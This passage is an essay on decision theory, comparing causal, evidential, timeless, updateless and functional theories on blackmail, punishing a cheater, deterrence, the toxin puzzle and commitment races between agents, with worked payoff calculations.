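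She may also be able to pay some blackmailers and refuse others. One participant in the discussion of Armstrong's post suggested paying only those who would have threatened even someone certain to refuse, and only if nobody, including the blackmailers themselves, had deliberately made them that way. Without that second condition, a blackmailer who threatens only people likely to pay could profit by turning himself into one who threatens regardless. The rule is sensible, but she would need to know how the blackmailer came to be as he is, and she is unlikely to learn that from a letter.

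### When most people pay

Armstrong's later post *Blackmail, continued* (2014) considers threats against a whole group. His example is the American prosecutor who brings many charges so that the accused will plead guilty to a lesser one. For this to work, the prosecutor must sometimes go to trial against someone who rejects the bargain and secure a harsh sentence. Someone who announces that she will never accept a bargain may be the one the prosecutor makes an example of to frighten the others.

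If everyone followed updateless decision theory, everyone would refuse and the prosecutor would gain nothing from the threats. If everyone could read everyone else's mind, he would leave the refusers alone, because punishing them would not affect people who were going to give in anyway. Armstrong concludes that in the real world, even a perfect updateless agent must sometimes give in.

The discussion under the post mentions a population of ten updateless agents and 1,000 causal ones. Suppose that a blackmailer with the baron's payoffs can't tell them apart, and that he has to punish every refusal to keep the others paying. If the ten refuse, threatening everybody brings him

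1,000 × 10 − 10 × 100 = 9,000

so he goes ahead. Each of the ten loses 100 by refusing and would have lost only 10 by paying. Now suppose that there are 101 updateless agents, and that they reason so similarly that either all of them refuse or none do. If they all refuse, the blackmailer gains 10,000 from the payers and loses 10,100 on the refusers, so he is better off threatening nobody. Agents with the same theory and the same payoffs should therefore pay when there are ten of them and refuse when there are 101, provided that the blackmailer knows how many there are.

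A small group of refusers could protect itself by adopting a sign that lets the blackmailer recognise its members. The payers must also know that he can recognise them. Otherwise, payers who see him spare a refuser will conclude that they can refuse too. The sign must also be hard to copy, because every payer would like to be mistaken for a refuser.

Refusing doesn't help against a threatener who ignores whether the target is likely to refuse. One commenter compared prosecutors to a short script that threatens everybody with many charges, accepts any guilty plea, and otherwise seeks the heaviest sentence. Another answered that prosecutors follow the script because it works, so they might abandon it if it stopped working. That is plausible, but a few refusals wouldn't stop it working. A third pointed out that the courts couldn't cope if most defendants insisted on a trial. Defendants could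 therefore defeat the practice together, but each has a reason to take the plea bargain and let others refuse.

### The victim who already has the letter

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and that you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people, though not infallible, and you are certain you will never be in this position again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Functional decision theory tells you to refuse because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed, but he can't see why that matters to somebody who is already being blackmailed.

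A commenter replied, correctly, that functional decision theory recommends paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. If ruin costs $1,000,000, the theory recommends paying $1 unless *u* is below one in a million. But as Schwarz answered, his objection only requires that the blackmailer be reliable enough for the theory to recommend refusing. Suppose *u* is one in ten million. Among ten million people who would refuse, one on average receives a letter and loses $1,000,000. Ten million people who would pay lose $1 each, or $10,000,000 in total. Refusing therefore costs a tenth as much on average, but the person who is ruined could have avoided it by paying $1.

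The usual reply is that we should judge agents by their policies. Schwarz grants that selfish followers of functional decision theory often do better on average across a population, and that an engineer building an agent would have reason to care about that. But he thinks a better test of a decision theory is how well it does across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. By that test, an agent facing a blackmailer does far better by paying than by refusing.

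Another case from *Functional Decision Theory* shows that this test depends on what counts as the same problem. A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Among people who receive this letter, those who pay never have termites and those who refuse always do. An evidential decision theorist therefore pays. Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse, because paying does nothing about termites. If the chance of termites is *t*, the average losses are

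paying: *t* × 1,000,000 + (1 − *t*) × 1,000

refusing: *t* × 1,000,000

A comparison of people who receive the letter therefore has to hold fixed whether they have termites, rather than just look at how they end up. Schwarz holds the blackmail fixed too. Yudkowsky and Soares hold only the termites fixed, because the blackmailer's decision depended on a prediction of the victim's. This is the same dispute as in Newcomb's problem, and choosing either measure of success already means taking a side. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict about the $1 from neutral premises.

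If a refuser is certain that she will refuse, she can infer from the letter's arrival that the blackmailer has misjudged her. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that she refuses even when she knows this. But then this threat didn't depend on her policy, which seems to be a reason to pay. She still can't make an exception, because every refuser who receives a letter can draw the same inference. Paying in such cases would mean paying every time, and the blackmailer would foresee it.

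She can pay if her reason for doing so is evidence that doesn't come from her own intention to refuse. For example, if she learns that the blackmailer sent the same letter to everyone in town, she can pay without becoming someone who pays every time she is threatened. This only holds if blackmailers can't easily fake such evidence.

Some defenders argue that the person reading the letter may be only a hypothetical victim in the blackmailer's prediction, in which case refusing prevents the real blackmail. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is the real version of himself. The defenders' argument has some force if the blackmailer simulates victims in detail, as in Neal's account of a near-perfect Newcomb predictor, but none if the blackmailer merely asks around about their character.

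The policy standard is good advice for anyone who hasn't received a letter. It is harder to accept for the one refuser in ten million who suffers all the harm from the policy and has gained nothing from it.

Schwarz also doubts that the policy standard always favours functional decision theory. He imagines a man deciding whether to have a child, knowing that it would make him miserable. The man has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So the theory recommends having the child, while a causal decision theorist remains childless and happy. One commenter objected that the two agents face different problems, because only the follower of functional decision theory risks his own existence by choosing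 not to have children. This objection to the comparison is fair, but it doesn't make the recommendation easier to accept.

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim of success to "fair" problems, in which the result depends only on what the agent does in the dilemma. This excludes cases such as a mind reader rewarding people for using a rival theory. They admit they have no formal definition of fairness. Schwarz replies that a causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair by the same standard, since the result also depends on what is already in the box.

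His own way to resist blackmail is to change what the agent cares about. A causal decision theorist with enough pride would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than pay, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. To refuse the $1,000 demand, she would have to value her pride at more than $999,000. Giving the agent a taste for revenge removed the puzzle from the cheating game in the same way.

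Pride is effective against a blackmailer who predicts how victims will respond. But an agent who is always that proud will also defy a blackmailer who sends the same letter to everybody, and will lose $1,000,000 where a timeless agent would pay $1,000. She could avoid this if her pride made her defy only blackmailers who chose her because they expected her to give in. She would then make much the same choices as a timeless agent, while still believing that causal decision theory is correct.

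## Punishing a defection that has already happened

A blackmail victim who refuses after the letter has arrived takes a large loss to follow a policy that has already failed to protect her. B is in the same position once A has cheated, because B loses 1 by punishing and recovers nothing. In 2009 the people developing timeless and updateless decision theory discussed this game online and found that the two theories might give different answers.

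### The 2009 exchange

The discussion began with a different puzzle. Yudkowsky imagined an agent that will wake up as twenty copies. If a coin lands heads, 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms, and if it lands tails the numbers are reversed. He asks every copy in a green room whether he should give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red one. The copies reason alike, so they all give the same answer, and each cares about the total. A copy that finds itself in a green room and updates on this thinks heads is 90% likely, so it values saying yes at

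0.9 × (18 − 6) + 0.1 × (2 − 54) = $5.60

Before the experiment, when heads is only 50% likely, the same answer is worth

0.5 × (18 − 6) + 0.5 × (2 − 54) = −$20

The agent therefore wants its copies to say no, but they will say yes. Yudkowsky argued that an agent with this conflict would rewrite itself to stop updating on such evidence.

The economist Robin Hanson thought it was too soon to blame updating for the problem in this case. Game theory already had many ordinary cases in which the best plan conflicts with the best act, and he wanted to see those resolved first. The first reply was that updateless decision theory seemed to solve every such problem with a single agent, while games with several players were still unsolved. Hanson pointed out that the ordinary cases all involve several agents, so it was odd to claim a solution that left them out.

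Hanson then offered the cheating game, without fixed payoffs, as a simple case. Wei Dai thought the conflict arose when B updates on A's having cheated and starts to treat the cheating as unchangeable. If A can predict B accurately and both know this, B can reason that deciding to punish makes it more likely that A foresaw punishment, and so less likely that A cheated. Wei Dai did not think this solved the whole problem, because A might reason similarly and cheat no matter what it expects B to do.

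Yudkowsky replied that an agent using updateless decision theory does punish the cheater, and so makes the same decision before and after the cheating. He admitted that his own timeless decision theory has difficulty with the case.

### What a policy of punishing is worth

Suppose that A predicts B's policy correctly with probability *p*, whichever policy B has, and acts on the prediction. If B is a punisher, A deals fairly when its prediction is right, and cheats and suffers for it when its prediction is wrong. If B is a forgiver, A cheats when it is right and deals fairly when it is wrong. B's average payoffs are

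punishing: *p* × 2 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 3*p* − 1

forgiving: *p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × 2 = 2 − 2*p*

Punishing is the better policy when *p* is above 0.6. At 0.9, a punisher averages 1.7 and a forgiver 0.2.

A has to predict more accurately than the hitchhiker's driver had to, because B loses half as much by punishing as it gains from fair dealing, whereas the fare was tiny compared with the value of the rescue. If B lost *c* by punishing instead of 1, the threshold would be (2 + *c*)/(4 + *c*), which is about 0.86 when *c* is 10. The harm to A doesn't affect the threshold, as long as it is large enough to make A prefer fair dealing when it expects punishment.

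A may recognise punishers more reliably than forgivers, or the reverse. Let *q* be the chance that A cheats a punisher and *r* the chance that it cheats a forgiver. A punisher averages 2 − 3*q* and a forgiver 2 − 2*r*, so punishing is better when 3*q* is less than 2*r*. If A sometimes cheats but is equally likely to cheat either kind, *q* equals *r* and forgiving is better. Accuracy that doesn't come from B's own policy gives B no reason to punish, as with Neal's predictor who sorts people by age and schooling.

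The threshold of 0.6 also depends on A following its forecasts, which A might not do if it knew its own error rate. Suppose that half of all Bs are punishers and A is right 70% of the time. When A takes a B for a forgiver, the chance of punishment is still 30%, so cheating is worth 3 − 4 × 0.3 = 1.8 to A. That is less than the 2 it would get by dealing fairly, so A deals fairly with everyone, and the punishers end up protecting the forgivers. If only 30% of Bs were punishers, the chance of punishment would fall to about 16%, and A would cheat the Bs it took for forgivers.

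Once A has cheated, none of these figures describes B's position, because B must choose between 0 for forgiving and −1 for punishing. Punishing is then a certain loss of 1. If 100 punishers each meet an A that predicts correctly 90% of the time, ninety get 2 each and ten get −1 each, for a total of 170. A hundred forgivers would get only 20 in total, because A would mistake ten of them for punishers and those ten would get 2 each. If the ten cheated punishers had forgiven A, the punishers' total would have been 180, provided that the As had made the same predictions. A causal decision theorist accepts that condition because the predictions came first. A defender of the policy of punishing replies that people who forgive after being cheated are forgivers, and these As would have cheated them nine times in ten.

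### Why timeless decision theory has difficulty

Yudkowsky contrasted the cheating game with Parfit's hitchhiker, where he thought timeless decision theory gives the right answer. The traveller at the cash machine can still reason that she would not have got the ride if she were not going to pay. Getting the ride is consistent with her belief that the driver takes people who will pay, because she is about to pay.

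B believed that A would not cheat a punisher. If B sets the output of its computation to "punish", its beliefs therefore imply that A dealt fairly. But A has just cheated, so B must have been wrong about A or about how well A could read it. Once B updates on this, it no longer has grounds to think that A's move depended on its reply. Its motive for punishing may then disappear, because B is again comparing −1 for punishing with 0 for not punishing.

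According to Yudkowsky, the underlying problem is that B's payoff depends not just on what B does but on what B would do if A cheated, even when A deals fairly and B never has to respond. He claimed that timeless decision theory is sure to get the best result only when the agent's payoff doesn't depend on what it would have done in situations that didn't arise.

By Yudkowsky's own standard, this is a serious defect. In an earlier exchange with Hanson, he had said that inconsistency over time is always wrong, partly because it makes an agent unstable when it reflects on itself. Hanson's example was that we want to commit ourselves to punishing people who hurt us, but are reluctant to make the effort once they have done it. Yudkowsky answered that an agent able to rewrite itself would remove the reluctance. He also argues that agents following the older theories would choose to imitate timeless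 decision theory if they could. In the cheating game, a timeless B that foresaw its own change of mind would have the same kind of reason to make itself updateless.

An updateless B does not change its mind after A cheats, so A has no such change to foresee. B chooses the reply to the input "A has cheated" that does best across all the histories it thought possible at the start, including those in which A foresaw the reply and dealt fairly. It therefore still compares 3*p* − 1 with 2 − 2*p* after the cheating. Functional decision theory also keeps to the earlier comparison after the agent has seen the outcome, so it should give the same answer.

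| Theory | The traveller at the cash machine | B after A has cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Keeps the $1,000 | Forgives |
| Evidential | Keeps the $1,000 | Forgives |
| Timeless | Pays | Probably forgives |
| Updateless | Pays | Punishes if *p* was above 0.6 |

The updateless verdict has the uncomfortable consequence that B punishes an A it knows punishment could never have deterred. Suppose that nine in ten As predict B perfectly, while the tenth cheats everyone without looking at B. A punisher averages 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7 and a forgiver gets 0, so punishing is the better policy. But the only As that ever cheat a punisher are those that ignore its policy, so whenever the updateless B punishes, it knows it is facing one of them.

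B can't excuse an unresponsive A when all it knows is that A cheated, just as the blackmail victim can't make an exception for mistaken threats. If unresponsive As had a mark that the others couldn't copy, B's plan could treat them separately, and B would do better to forgive any A with the mark.

### When the cheating should have been impossible

Yudkowsky soon doubted whether even updateless decision theory was safe. Suppose that A's predictions are perfect, that A never cheats someone it expects to punish, and that B is a punisher. It is then logically impossible for A to cheat B. If B knows all this and still sees A cheat, it has apparently seen a contradiction. B might conclude that no copy of its decision process could be in this situation. Its reply would then affect nothing, and it would have no reason to prefer punishing.

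That conclusion would leave B open to being cheated, because A could foresee it. A decides whether to cheat by working out how B would respond, which means running B's reasoning on the input "A has cheated". If the B in this calculation answers "punish", that answer stops A from cheating, so the situation B was responding to never really occurs. If B instead gave up on punishing because it reasoned that its situation was impossible, A would cheat.

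Yudkowsky suggested that B might have to use A's uncertainty instead of its own. A hasn't yet decided and still regards cheating as possible, even though B may be able to prove that A won't cheat. He thought the matter was complicated and left it unsettled.

Another participant answered that B never needs to be certain. If A might cheat even a punisher, then B should expect to be cheated occasionally, and there is no contradiction to explain. This participant added that updateless decision theory doesn't update on logical conclusions any more than on observations. Yudkowsky called the first assumption convenient. He asked what B should do if A's cheating shows that B was mistaken about which algorithm A runs, and he thought B would get into trouble if it ignored its own conclusions about A. The answer was that B can use such a conclusion without updating on it, by making its plan depend on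 what it concludes.

For imperfect predictors, the participant seems to be right. With *p* at 0.99, A cheats one punisher in a hundred, so B's plan needs a response to being cheated as well as to fair dealing. A version of updateless decision theory that chooses the whole plan at once also includes a response to cheating, without first having to establish whether cheating can happen. But perfect predictors still pose a problem for the theory's foundations. To evaluate its response to cheating correctly, B must work out what A would have done if B had responded differently, even though both are fixed computations. This requires an account of logical counterfactuals, which the theory lacks.

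The participant's answer also makes B's starting beliefs very important. Suppose B first thought that A was right 90% of the time, and later found evidence that the figure was nearer 50%. If the evidence has nothing to do with the cheating, B's plan can include forgiving A when it turns up. If the only evidence is the cheating itself, B goes on punishing because of an estimate that it may no longer believe. A bad initial estimate can therefore keep harming an updateless agent long after an updating agent would have dropped it.

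### Deterrence and desert

Courts face B's choice whenever they sentence someone who would never have offended again. In 2011 the online essay *Crime and punishment* argued that advances in psychology and neuroscience were undermining blame, and that justice should aim at good outcomes such as deterring crime. A commenter writing as SilasBarta replied that we can't be people who would punish, and benefit from others knowing it, unless we also punish when a crime occurs. The same argument applies directly to the cheating game.

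Another commenter gave the example of a man who murders his wife and would clearly never murder anyone else. Locking him up makes him suffer, costs the state money and prevents no further crime by him. A ban on remarrying would protect the public more cheaply. But if that were the known penalty, other people thinking of killing their spouses would have much less to fear.

SilasBarta distinguished two ways punishment can deter. It can work causally, when people see an offender suffer and learn from it, or "subjunctively", when they correctly foresee what would happen to them, whether or not anyone has been punished yet. Another commenter illustrated the difference with a robot policeman whose program anyone can read. A criminal mastermind reads the program, learns that the robot shoots violent offenders and calls off his plans. An ordinary thug changes his ways only after seeing the robot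 shoot other people. If every criminal were like the mastermind, the robot could prevent crime without shooting anyone.

Another commenter imagined a president announcing that refusing to pay taxes would no longer be a crime. Tax evaders would still have been jailed in the past, but those punishments would immediately stop deterring people. Past punishments deter people only as long as they take them as a guide to what will happen next.

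One participant objected that the two kinds of deterrence are hard to separate, because the mastermind had to learn to read programs, probably by running many of them and seeing what they did. The participant made the same point about a hypothetical American threat, just after the Second World War, to bomb any other country that tried to build nuclear weapons. Much of the threat's force would have come from the bombs already dropped on Japan. This is a fair point about how people learn to make forecasts, but it doesn't affect SilasBarta's argument, which needs only a forecast that depends on what the punisher would do.

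The argument is strongest for a whole society. A state that jails the wife-murderer has already gained from its policy, because other people considered the same crime and held back. It would be inconsistent for the state to accept that protection and then refuse to punish. But if A and B meet only once and A cheats, B's readiness to punish has not protected it, and the fair dealing that this readiness was supposed to secure exists only in histories that didn't happen. It is true almost by definition that one can't be a punisher without punishing, but this doesn't yet show that a cheated B has a reason to punish. B could reply that it would now rather not be a punisher. To answer this, a defender has to count B's gains in those other histories, as updateless decision theory does.

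A forgiver can also get the benefits when A's forecasts are fallible. If A mistakes it for a punisher, the forgiver gets 2 and never bears the loss from punishing. But B can't count on this when A is good at predicting what B will do.

Most people do not punish for any of these reasons. The essay reports a study which concluded that people don't punish to deter crime. They seem to want offenders to get what they deserve, a view that philosophers call retributivism. One commenter replied that outrage can deter crime without anyone intending it to, just as lust leads animals to reproduce without planning to. SilasBarta suggested that our sense of justice is how we experience this logic of deterrence. We feel that somebody ought to suffer, even though the crime is over and punishing takes resources.

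That may explain where the feeling came from, although the commenters offer no evidence about its history. The two views still differ. The philosopher Immanuel Kant wrote in 1797 that if the people of an island decided to break up their society and scatter across the world, they would first have to execute the last murderer in their prison. An updateless agent could also punish the murderer just before the break-up, when there is nobody left to deter, but only if the murderer's decision had depended on a forecast of the penalty. Kant thought the murderer's guilt was enough to require the execution.

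Punishment also means something different in the two views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* describes it as intended to be both burdensome and reprobative (expressing condemnation). B's punishment is burdensome, since it takes 4 from A, but it needn't condemn anything. B would have the same reason to impose the loss even if B thought cheating was perfectly acceptable, because A responds only to the payoffs.

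Responsibility is another point of difference. A note added to *Crime and punishment* after the discussion accepts that an efficient system of deterrence needs some idea of culpability, and should give lighter punishments to people whom no penalty could deter. This gives a reason for an insanity defence that doesn't rely on free will. People who can't be deterred correspond to the unresponsive As with a mark, whom an updateless B forgives because sparing them doesn't encourage anyone else. A retributivist would spare an insane offender because he doesn't deserve to suffer, but would have no reason to spare a cold and stubborn one who knew what he was doing.

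### Intending to punish and punishing

Philosophers had met the same difficulty decades earlier in arguments about nuclear weapons. In 1978 the American philosopher Gregory Kavka described cases in which an agent can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by intending to retaliate, and the intention is very likely to work. But retaliation would harm innocent people on a huge scale, and if the attack came anyway, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

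Kavka thought such cases led to paradoxes. It can be right to intend to do something that it would be wrong to do. But a fully rational and good agent can't form that intention, because she knows she would have no adequate reason to act on it. It may therefore be right for her to try to corrupt herself into someone who would retaliate.

His toxin puzzle of 1983 leaves morality out. A billionaire will pay you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A machine detects whether you have the intention, and the billionaire pays before you are due to drink. You are then free to change your mind. Kavka argued that you would probably fail to get the money, because you know at midnight that you will have no reason to drink, and people can't intend to do what they see no reason to do. Likewise, B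 can't sincerely intend to punish if it knows that it will judge the punishment by its effects.

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier drew the opposite lesson. He argued in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt a deterrent intention after accounting for the chance that it will fail, it is also rational to carry it out when it does fail. On his view, a rational agent judges her policies first and bases her judgement of each act on them. In the cheating game, the payoff of 3*p* − 1 already includes a loss of 1 in the cases where A cheats, so A's cheating does not show that B's policy was a mistake.

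Critics, including Kavka, replied that only forming the intention had been rational, not carrying it out. In 1984 Parfit imagined a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. Threats are now useless against him, so taking the drug was rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational.

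In a variant of the cheating game, a stranger offers B 10 units, paid as soon as it swallows a pill that will make it want to punish the next person who interrupts it. Acquiring this disposition is rational, so on a simple reading of Gauthier's principle, acting on it is rational too. That seems plainly wrong if B can still resist, since punishing would leave B worse off and the payment doesn't depend on it. Timeless and updateless decision theory avoid this result because the stranger didn't base the payment on a prediction of what B would do afterwards.

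By 1994 Gauthier had narrowed his claim, holding that it is rational to carry out a plan only if the agent can still expect to do better by following it than if she had never adopted it. The hitchhiker passes this test, because paying costs her $1,000 but she would have died in the desert without the plan to pay. B fails it, because punishing leaves B at −1, while an A that reads B well would have left it at 0 if B had been a forgiver all along. The test therefore supports keeping a promise that has worked but not carrying out a threat that has failed, since the failed threat leaves its maker worse off than if she had never made it.

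Timeless decision theory comes close to this position, since an agent that follows it pays the driver but hesitates to punish the cheat. The distinction is appealing because it never requires anyone to suffer for a plan that has only harmed her. But it leaves B defenceless against an A that predicts accurately, because A can safely ignore B's threat if B will forgive whenever the threat fails.

Schwarz rejects the step from policies to acts altogether. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* he argues that a person directly controls only her present choice. In deciding what to do now, she should ignore what would happen if she chose differently at some other time, and treat even her own future acts like those of another agent. He compares her situation to that of two players who both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players would have been better off if both had cooperated,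 but neither could bring that about alone, so each did as well as it could.

By this reasoning, once A has cheated B, the meeting in which A deals fairly is irrelevant to B, because B can't bring it about. A defender of timeless or updateless decision theory would say that this already assumes the causal account of control. If A made its forecast by running B's reasoning, then B's reasoning influenced what A did. Schwarz could accept this and still point out that B's reasoning can no longer influence it.

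### Choosing an act or keeping a commitment

One recent proposal for settling the argument is to treat these theories as accounts of commitment instead of choice. Causal decision theorists already agree that B should commit itself to punishing if it can do so before A makes its forecast. So B might make one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. From then on it pays drivers, refuses predictable blackmailers and punishes cheats. It needn't claim that its choices affect the past, or that punishing is rational. When A cheats, B can admit that forgiving would be better for itself and still punish A out of a kind of loyalty to its earlier self.

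This is a more believable account of how a person might punish at a loss. People sometimes get up early because they told themselves the night before that they would. The philosopher William MacAskill has described a case that tests the limits of such loyalty. You must take one of two boxes, and you can see a bomb in the left one that will burn you to death. Taking the right one costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box. She would have put no bomb there if she had expected you to take the left one.

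If an agent would accept a one in a trillion trillion chance of death to save $100, the best commitment beforehand is to take the left box. Under functional decision theory, the agent should therefore take that box even when it contains the bomb. Many people regard this as a refutation of the theory. The commitment account at least makes the choice understandable as keeping a promise, but it leaves open whether anyone should keep a promise when doing so means death.

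It also assumes that B has already committed to punishing. If B has bound itself, it has nothing left to decide after A cheats. If B can still choose, or never thought about the matter until A cheated, it must still decide whether to punish. A causal decision theorist will tell B to forgive now and commit to punishing next time. An updateless decision theorist will tell B to punish now, because it should follow the best plan even if it never adopted one.

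The two also disagree about which commitments to make. Suppose A studies B closely on Monday, B considers binding itself on Tuesday, and A moves on Wednesday based on Monday's results. A causal decision theorist sees no reason for B to commit to punishing A, since nothing B does on Tuesday can change what A found on Monday. An updateless decision theorist thinks A already learned on Monday what B would decide on Tuesday, so B should decide to punish. The defender of the commitment account answers that almost nobody is studied that closely before committing. That is probably true of people, but it doesn't settle what B should do if A really has copied B's mind.

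So the two sides can agree on every number in the cheating game, including that a punisher averages more once *p* is above 0.6, and that punishing A now lowers B's payoff by 1 and changes nothing else. They first disagree about whether B, when choosing its reply, should take into account the forecasts that depended on that reply. Under both timeless and updateless decision theory, it should. Those two theories then differ on whether B should keep taking into account histories it now knows didn't happen, and B will punish only if it does.

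An engineer building B would have good reason to build one that punishes, provided that A's forecasts were accurate enough and depended on B's policy. The case is weaker for a B that has already been cheated, because it also has to decide which earlier point of view to adopt. In the game as stated, *p* is given and the plan starts before A's forecast, but in a real dispute B would have held different beliefs about A at different times. If B goes back to when it thought A was right 90% of the time, the best plan was to punish. At some earlier time it may have thought A's forecasts were no better than a coin toss, and the best plan then was to forgive, since forgiving was worth 1 and punishing 0.5.

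## When both sides can refuse to yield

The case for building B to punish cheating assumes that A looks at B's policy and adjusts to it. Wei Dai worried in 2009 that A might reason similarly and cheat no matter what it expects B to do. If B can foresee this, it should plan to forgive such an A, because punishing wouldn't deter it. But then A does best by being an agent that cheats regardless, for much the same reason that B does best by being one that punishes cheating regardless.

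Each side now has a firm policy and a soft one. A's firm policy is to always cheat, and its soft policy is to be responsive, adjusting to what it predicts B will do. B's firm policy is to always punish cheating, and its soft policy is to yield, forgiving an A that it can't deter. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B always punishes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A is responsive | 2, 2 | 2, 2 or 3, 0 |
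| A always cheats | −1, −1 | 3, 0 |

If both are firm, A cheats, B punishes, and each ends up with −1. If both are soft, they get 2 each when A adapts to B, but A gets 3 and B gets 0 when B adapts to A. If those two cases are equally likely, A averages 2.5 and B averages 1.

With those averages in the top right corner, the game is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each driver would most like the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. Chicken has two stable outcomes, and in each, one side holds firm and the other gives way. An outsider might prefer the outcome in which A gives way, because the payoffs then add up to 4 instead of 3, but neither player cares about the total.

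Timeless decision theory doesn't settle which agent yields. If B adapts to A's policy, A's best policy is to always cheat, which is worth 3 to A. If A adapts to B's policy, B's best policy is to always punish, which is worth 2 to B. Each calculation depends on the other agent adapting, so they can't both be correct.

One participant in an online discussion of the theory stated the problem more formally. Let *f*(*X*) be B's best reply once it knows that A follows the algorithm *X*. A can then choose the *X* that does best against *f*(*X*), which gives the game a definite solution. But starting with B gives a different solution, and the theory has no rule for which agent to start with. In the cheating game, starting with A leads to 3 and 0, and starting with B leads to 2 each.

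The problem doesn't arise for exact copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because one computation produces both choices. It could also disappear here if A and B were copies that chose a policy before learning which role each would have. Fair dealing would then be worth 2 on average, compared with 1.5 for unpunished cheating. Two strangers who already know their roles can't rely on this.

It also isn't enough for each side to be able to read the other's mind. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu et al., 2025) describes games in which players submit programs that read each other's code before acting. Such programs can make cooperation stable in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, for example by cooperating only with a program that does the same thing as themselves. But according to a general result called a folk theorem, they can also sustain any feasible outcome that gives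 each player at least what it could secure alone.

In the cheating game, A can secure 2 by dealing fairly and B can secure 0 by forgiving. Every division between "2 each" and "3 for A, 0 for B" therefore qualifies, including 2.5 for A and 1 for B, the result if A cheats half the time and B forgives it. Programs that expect the same division can keep to it, but programs that expect different divisions can still leave both sides with −1.

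### Racing to commit

If each side does best when the other adapts, each has a reason to settle its policy first. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the resulting contest, in which each side tries to bind itself to a demand before the other does. Kokotajlo considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls these agents both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and will themselves give in to a credible threat unless they are worried enough about their reputation. So when two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

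"First" here refers to the order of steps in each agent's reasoning, not to clock time. Each agent learns about the other while deciding what to do, and yields to the commitments it has learned about so far. An agent can therefore lose just by thinking about its opponent. If B thinks about A long enough to conclude that A will cheat whatever B does, B has reason to forgive. If B had committed to punishing before thinking about A, A might have been the one to adapt.

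These agents would be better off as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains individually by committing early, when it knows least. Adopting updateless decision theory is one way to join the race to commit first, because it amounts to making many commitments at once. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless, and he is now glad he couldn't bind himself.

The worst case comes when both sides commit without knowing about each other. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two artificial agents alter their own code so that they will resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later and end up at war.

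Both solutions are standard formulas for dividing the gains from an agreement. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without an agreement. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. If A and B each get −1 when they fail to agree, the Nash solution to the cheating game gives them 2 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 2.27 and B about 1.45, which they would get if A cheated three times in eleven and B always forgave it. If A feels entitled to cheat that often and B regards any cheating as bullying, they will fight even though each meant only to resist bullies.

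Yudkowsky answered that commitment races occur only between agents who behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. He argued that a sensible agent refuses an unfair demand just often enough to make it unprofitable, so nobody gains by committing to the demand earlier. He had invented timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents must defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He recommended also doubting that whoever moves logically first gets almost everything, especially when the argument favours the agent with less computing power.

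Kokotajlo agreed that agents worth calling rational would probably handle these cases well, but he wasn't confident that the agents people build would be like that. Wei Dai was less sure that a solution existed. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and couldn't see how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory, even an informal one. Yudkowsky granted that he had described properties a solution should have but had no way to derive one.

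Another participant objected that the other side can follow the same reasoning. An agent may refuse to compromise because it thinks compromise would weaken its bargaining position, and it may avoid revising that belief for the same reason. If B punished cheating a quarter of the time, A would gain nothing by it. But if A committed to cheating before it learned this, it will cheat anyway, and both sides will lose whenever B punishes. Kokotajlo accepted the point. Nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in, since exploiting it would mean gaining from it, but others can still do it a great deal of harm.

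### Updateless agents with different beliefs

Martín Soto, who had worked on the subject with the researcher Abram Demski, argued in 2024 that two updateless agents may still clash, because they may start with different beliefs and therefore choose incompatible policies. He was disputing some people's expectation that very intelligent agents would avoid these clashes simply by being updateless.

The Chicken table shows how this can happen. Suppose that when both sides are soft, A averages 2.5 and B averages 1. A then does best to always cheat if it thinks that fewer than one in seven Bs always punish, and B does best to always punish if it thinks that fewer than half of As always cheat. If A estimates that 10% of Bs always punish, it expects 2.6 from always cheating and 2.45 from being responsive. If B estimates that 30% of As always cheat, it expects 1.1 from always punishing and 0.7 from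 yielding. Both hold firm and each gets −1, although each made the best choice given its own estimate.

The two agents could avoid the clash if one of them learned about the other and adapted. Soto's main argument is that an agent that adapts gives its opponent some control over what it does. If B forgives whenever it discovers that A can't be deterred, A has a reason to become undeterrable. But if B ignores everything it could learn about A, it will sometimes punish when doing so leaves it worse off, which it could have avoided by using a little of that information. There is no general rule for which information B should act on, because that depends on the sort of opponents it expects to meet.

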